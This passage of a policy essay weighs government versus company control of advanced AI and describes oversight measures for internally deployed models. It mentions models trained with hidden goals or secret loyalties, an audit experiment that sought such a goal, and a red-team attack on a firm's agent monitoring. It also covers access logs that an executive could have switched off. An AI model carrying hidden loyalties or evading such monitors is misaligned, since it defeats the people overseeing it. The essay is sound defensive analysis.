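Giving both the government and the company a veto protects the public only if they disagree. A president could protect the company from competitors in exchange for its help with surveillance. Bostrom recommends unusually close contact between the two, such as regular meetings with senior officials and placing government representatives inside the company, because he thinks ordinary regulation would be too slow. That contact would make such a bargain somewhat easier. Foreign shareholders might object if they knew about it, but a secret bargain would not be put to a shareholder vote.

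The jointly governed company has the same problem. Giving a third party, such as a legislative committee or a court, the right to see the records would make collusion riskier, because a secret bargain is harder to keep when more people have to keep it.

### Can voters hold a project to account?

The democratic argument for government control is that voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. A highly capable system could determine who has work, who wins wars and what people read. Those are public decisions, but a company answers mainly to its owners, whose votes depend on their wealth. American voters, who cannot replace OpenAI's board, gave the Democrats control of Congress in November 2026 and with it the power to investigate the Gulf chip deals.

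Governments also have duties that companies don't. The Constitution limits what the state may do to citizens, and freedom of information laws let outsiders request its records. The Intercept used such a law to obtain the Pentagon's AI contracts, but could not have used one to get a private firm's internal policies.

Secrecy is the main weakness of the democratic argument for government control. The government blacked out the oversight section of OpenAI's contract, and voters can't punish failures that the government keeps classified. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew of the Manhattan Project, and they learned very little about it. Vice President Harry Truman was not told until Franklin Roosevelt's death made him president. Elections are also years apart, while the dangerous period after a breakthrough might last months.

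Defenders of secrecy can answer that Congress could still give cleared members of both parties full access, as it does for some intelligence work. That would help, though members would depend on the project's own staff to explain what they were seeing.

The democratic argument is a convincing case that elected governments should decide whether a system may be used for war, policing or mass surveillance, which they can do without owning it. It is a much weaker case for a secret government project, because secrecy removes most of the accountability that was the reason for preferring the government.

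### What outsiders can see

Outsiders learn about a public model because customers complain about it, researchers test it and journalists write about its mistakes. They have none of these sources for a model that a firm uses only internally. Kwon and Casper explain that an internal model may also be more dangerous than the public version, because firms often keep "helpful-only" models, trained to comply with any request, for research. An internal system may be able to read the firm's code, start training runs and direct other AI systems.

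The law gives officials only a partial view. Kwon and Casper compared the main American and European rules as they stood in January 2026.

| Rules | Do they cover internal use? | What officials can get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | Disputed | Reports on models that go on the market; reports of serious incidents | The firm judges which changes need a new assessment |
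| California's SB 53 | Yes | Quarterly risk summaries; incident reports within 15 days | Nobody independently checks the summaries |
| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Yes | Similar summaries; incident reports within 72 hours; a register of developers | No independent check and no protection for whistleblowers |
| A federal bill of 2025, the AI Risk Evaluation Act | Not enforceable before release | Code, data and weights, on request | Officials must already know which firm to ask |

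Kwon and Casper think the EU AI Act probably covers systems that a firm puts into service for its own use, except those it builds solely for scientific research. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls this an open question. A firm that uses a model both to write code for its products and to run experiments could argue over whether the research exception applies.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has inspectors at nuclear plants with direct access to monitoring data, so it doesn't have to wait for the operator to report a problem. An AI regulator that relied on a firm's quarterly summaries would learn only what the firm chose to report, up to three months late. If research sped up as much as Davidson thinks possible, more than two years' worth of progress could happen in those three months.

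Systems inside a government agency are even harder for the public to learn about. California cannot demand risk summaries from a federal project, and competitors and customers may never encounter the project's models. Outsiders would depend on inspectors general, congressional committees and leaks for information.

Charnock and colleagues say developers should disclose how long their internal models work without human direction, from seconds to days, and how many changes to the training process a human expert reviews. They would also have developers report who has access to the models, what uses are prohibited and how much internal computing goes to them. The public would get summaries, while regulators and auditors would get the sensitive details. News of a big shift towards internal research could push competitors to do the same, which is a good reason to report the computing figure privately.

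### Making secret use harder

Logged access is the simplest protection against the executive in the earlier example. Everyone, including him, would have to use the system through software that records each request, and starting a system without safeguards would require permission from several people. Other staff would later review the records, because a suspicious pattern may appear only across many harmless-looking requests. Firms may resist, since a court could demand the logs as evidence against them. An executive could also order staff to turn off the logging, but an outside body that receives a copy of the records would at least notice when they stopped.

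Firms could also make rules against hidden instructions and train models to follow those rules. Davidson and colleagues want systems to refuse to insert secret loyalties or help anyone get around security, and want developers to publish as much of each model's rules as they safely can. Separate teams would write the rules, prepare the training data and train the model, so that no single team could easily hide a loyalty. After training, the firm could compute a digital fingerprint of the weights and store it in several places. If anyone later changed the weights, the fingerprint would no longer match, but it would not reveal a loyalty already present when training ended.

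Checking a model for hidden goals requires an independent audit. Davidson and colleagues describe an experiment in which auditors looked for a hidden goal that researchers had trained into a model. The teams that could examine the model's training data found the goal, but a team that could only ask the model questions did not. A government customer that tests a finished product is in the same position as the team that failed. Auditors would need access to the training data, the training code and the code's history of changes, which firms consider their most valuable secrets.

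Outside tests of a firm's own monitoring are also useful. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. Because Anthropic invited him, this is encouraging evidence about a cooperative firm, but it is weak evidence of what an auditor would find at a firm or agency with something to hide.

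*AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that governments offer firms energy and better security in return for information about their internal AI systems. It also recommends that each firm have a technical team to monitor internal use of these systems and a separate board to approve that use. A board that the chief executive appoints would not restrain him or her for long, so at least some of its members should answer to someone else.

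Legislative oversight matters most when the government is the developer or a close partner. The president could appoint a national project's auditors and classify their findings. Davidson and colleagues therefore want courts, legislative committees with members from all major parties and, ideally, allied governments to help oversee the project. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several developers and that no one person command enough military AI for a coup. Legislators who receive a secret warning would still need a lawful way to act on it quickly, such as a power to suspend the project's funding without first publicly explaining why.
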